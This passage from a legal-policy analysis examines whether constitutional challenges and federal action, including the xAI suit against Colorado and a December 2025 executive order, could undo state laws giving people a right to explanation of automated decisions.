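If the court rules for Colorado on 15 February 2027, for example, the attorney general could act on violations from 2 March onwards, but never on those from the statute's first two months. A renter whose landlord ignored his request for human review in January would have no remedy under the statute, because only the attorney general can enforce it. If the court never rules, it is unclear when the protection from enforcement ends. Meanwhile, the attorney general has kept drafting rules for a January start. The order does not cover the Colorado Privacy Act, so the state can still enforce that act's older opt-out.

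Colorado's legislature has also removed much of what xAI challenged. SB 26-189 has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and no mandatory risk assessments, so it has no obvious provision to challenge on equal protection grounds. It still requires notices and explanations, and the arguments about speech and interstate commerce remain available.

### Could the same arguments defeat a privacy law?

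The most plausible argument against a duty to explain is that it compels speech. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. That case was about advertising, and judges disagree about how far its rule extends.

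A disclosure such as "Your score was 66, and an eviction filing cost you 20 points" is plainly factual. Federal law has also required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, so striking down Minnesota's duty to give reasons would cast doubt on the federal requirement too.

Risk assessments are more open to legal challenge because they require a company to state its opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court contrasted this with a state privacy rule that only requires companies to publish how many requests they receive. An assessment of a scoring tool falls somewhere between the two. It includes facts, such as approval rates by race, but also a judgment that few companies will want to write down about whether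 the tool carries a risk of *unlawful* disparate impact.

The profiling opt-out compels no speech except the notice that goes with it, so a company would have to argue that it restricts speech, because data is information and a score is an opinion. The company could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products to doctors. But Vermont had singled out marketing and let others use the same records. The opt-out restricts how a company makes a decision, and a decision such as refusing someone an apartment is not speech. The laws are most vulnerable in their long lists of exemptions, since a challenger could ask why a bank may use data that a landlord may not. States can answer that most exemptions follow existing federal regulation, and they would probably win.

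Companies could argue that any of these laws interferes with interstate commerce, but the argument is weak against all of them. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not favour local companies or impose burdens on trade that clearly outweigh the local benefits. State privacy laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Explaining a score to a Minnesota renter is a smaller burden for a screening company than rebuilding barns is for a farmer.

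Equal protection is no help in challenging the opt-out or the right to contest, because residents of every race and sex can use them on the same terms. It could become relevant if a company found a racial gap in an assessment and responded by setting different cut-offs for different groups. A vagueness challenge to the phrase "if feasible" is also unpromising. The phrase is loose, but courts tolerate loose wording in civil rules for businesses.

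### The December 2025 executive order

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The order cannot repeal those laws, because under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. It can only direct federal officials to use powers they already have.

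A federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject, so EPIC slightly overstates its case when it also contends that no agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). However, it is hard to find a statute that gives any agency such authority over automated decisions in general.

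The order therefore works by putting pressure on states. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue them, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The order's most visible result is the department's part in the xAI case. Colorado replaced its act within weeks after the department entered the case, before any judge had found a constitutional problem. The suit was one reason, but Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the act in 2024, and businesses had lobbied for them throughout.

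The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most burdensome state laws, and told it to withhold from those states the part of their money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme that they don't need for building networks. It is unclear whether any state has lost money over an AI law. A state that did could argue that Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and that the 2021 act that created the programme contains none about AI. But a court could take years to agree, so the threat may still deter legislators from voting for an AI bill.

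The order's remaining instructions were even weaker. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on when federal law overrides state rules that require AI to alter truthful answers, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. A policy statement does not bind courts, and a rule that requires a company to explain a renter's score does not require AI to alter the score. The order also called for a federal statute, which Congress has not yet passed.

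### Different statutes, different risks

The main threat to Minnesota's privacy law is Congress, since one sentence like Section 15 in a federal statute would end both the opt-out and the right to contest. The federal AI bills would leave the law largely intact, and the executive order does not target it. Colorado's SB 26-189 faces more threats. A federal privacy bill could displace it, a federal AI bill could remove its duties on developers, xAI is already in court, and the administration has singled out Colorado once.

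A broadly worded ban on state AI laws might include California's rules on automated decisions, because they regulate "automated decisionmaking technology", even though they are legally part of a privacy law. A legislature that wants to protect a right to explanation from such a ban therefore has some reason to put it in a privacy statute and avoid mentioning AI. Doing so would not protect the right if the SECURE Data Act passed.

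None of these proposals would clearly preempt state civil rights law, and the SECURE Data Act expressly preserves the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Even if Congress passed the act, the woman with the career gap could still sue a California employer over biased software, and the renter could still make a screening company remove another man's eviction filing from his report. But neither would have a right to learn how the software had used their data.
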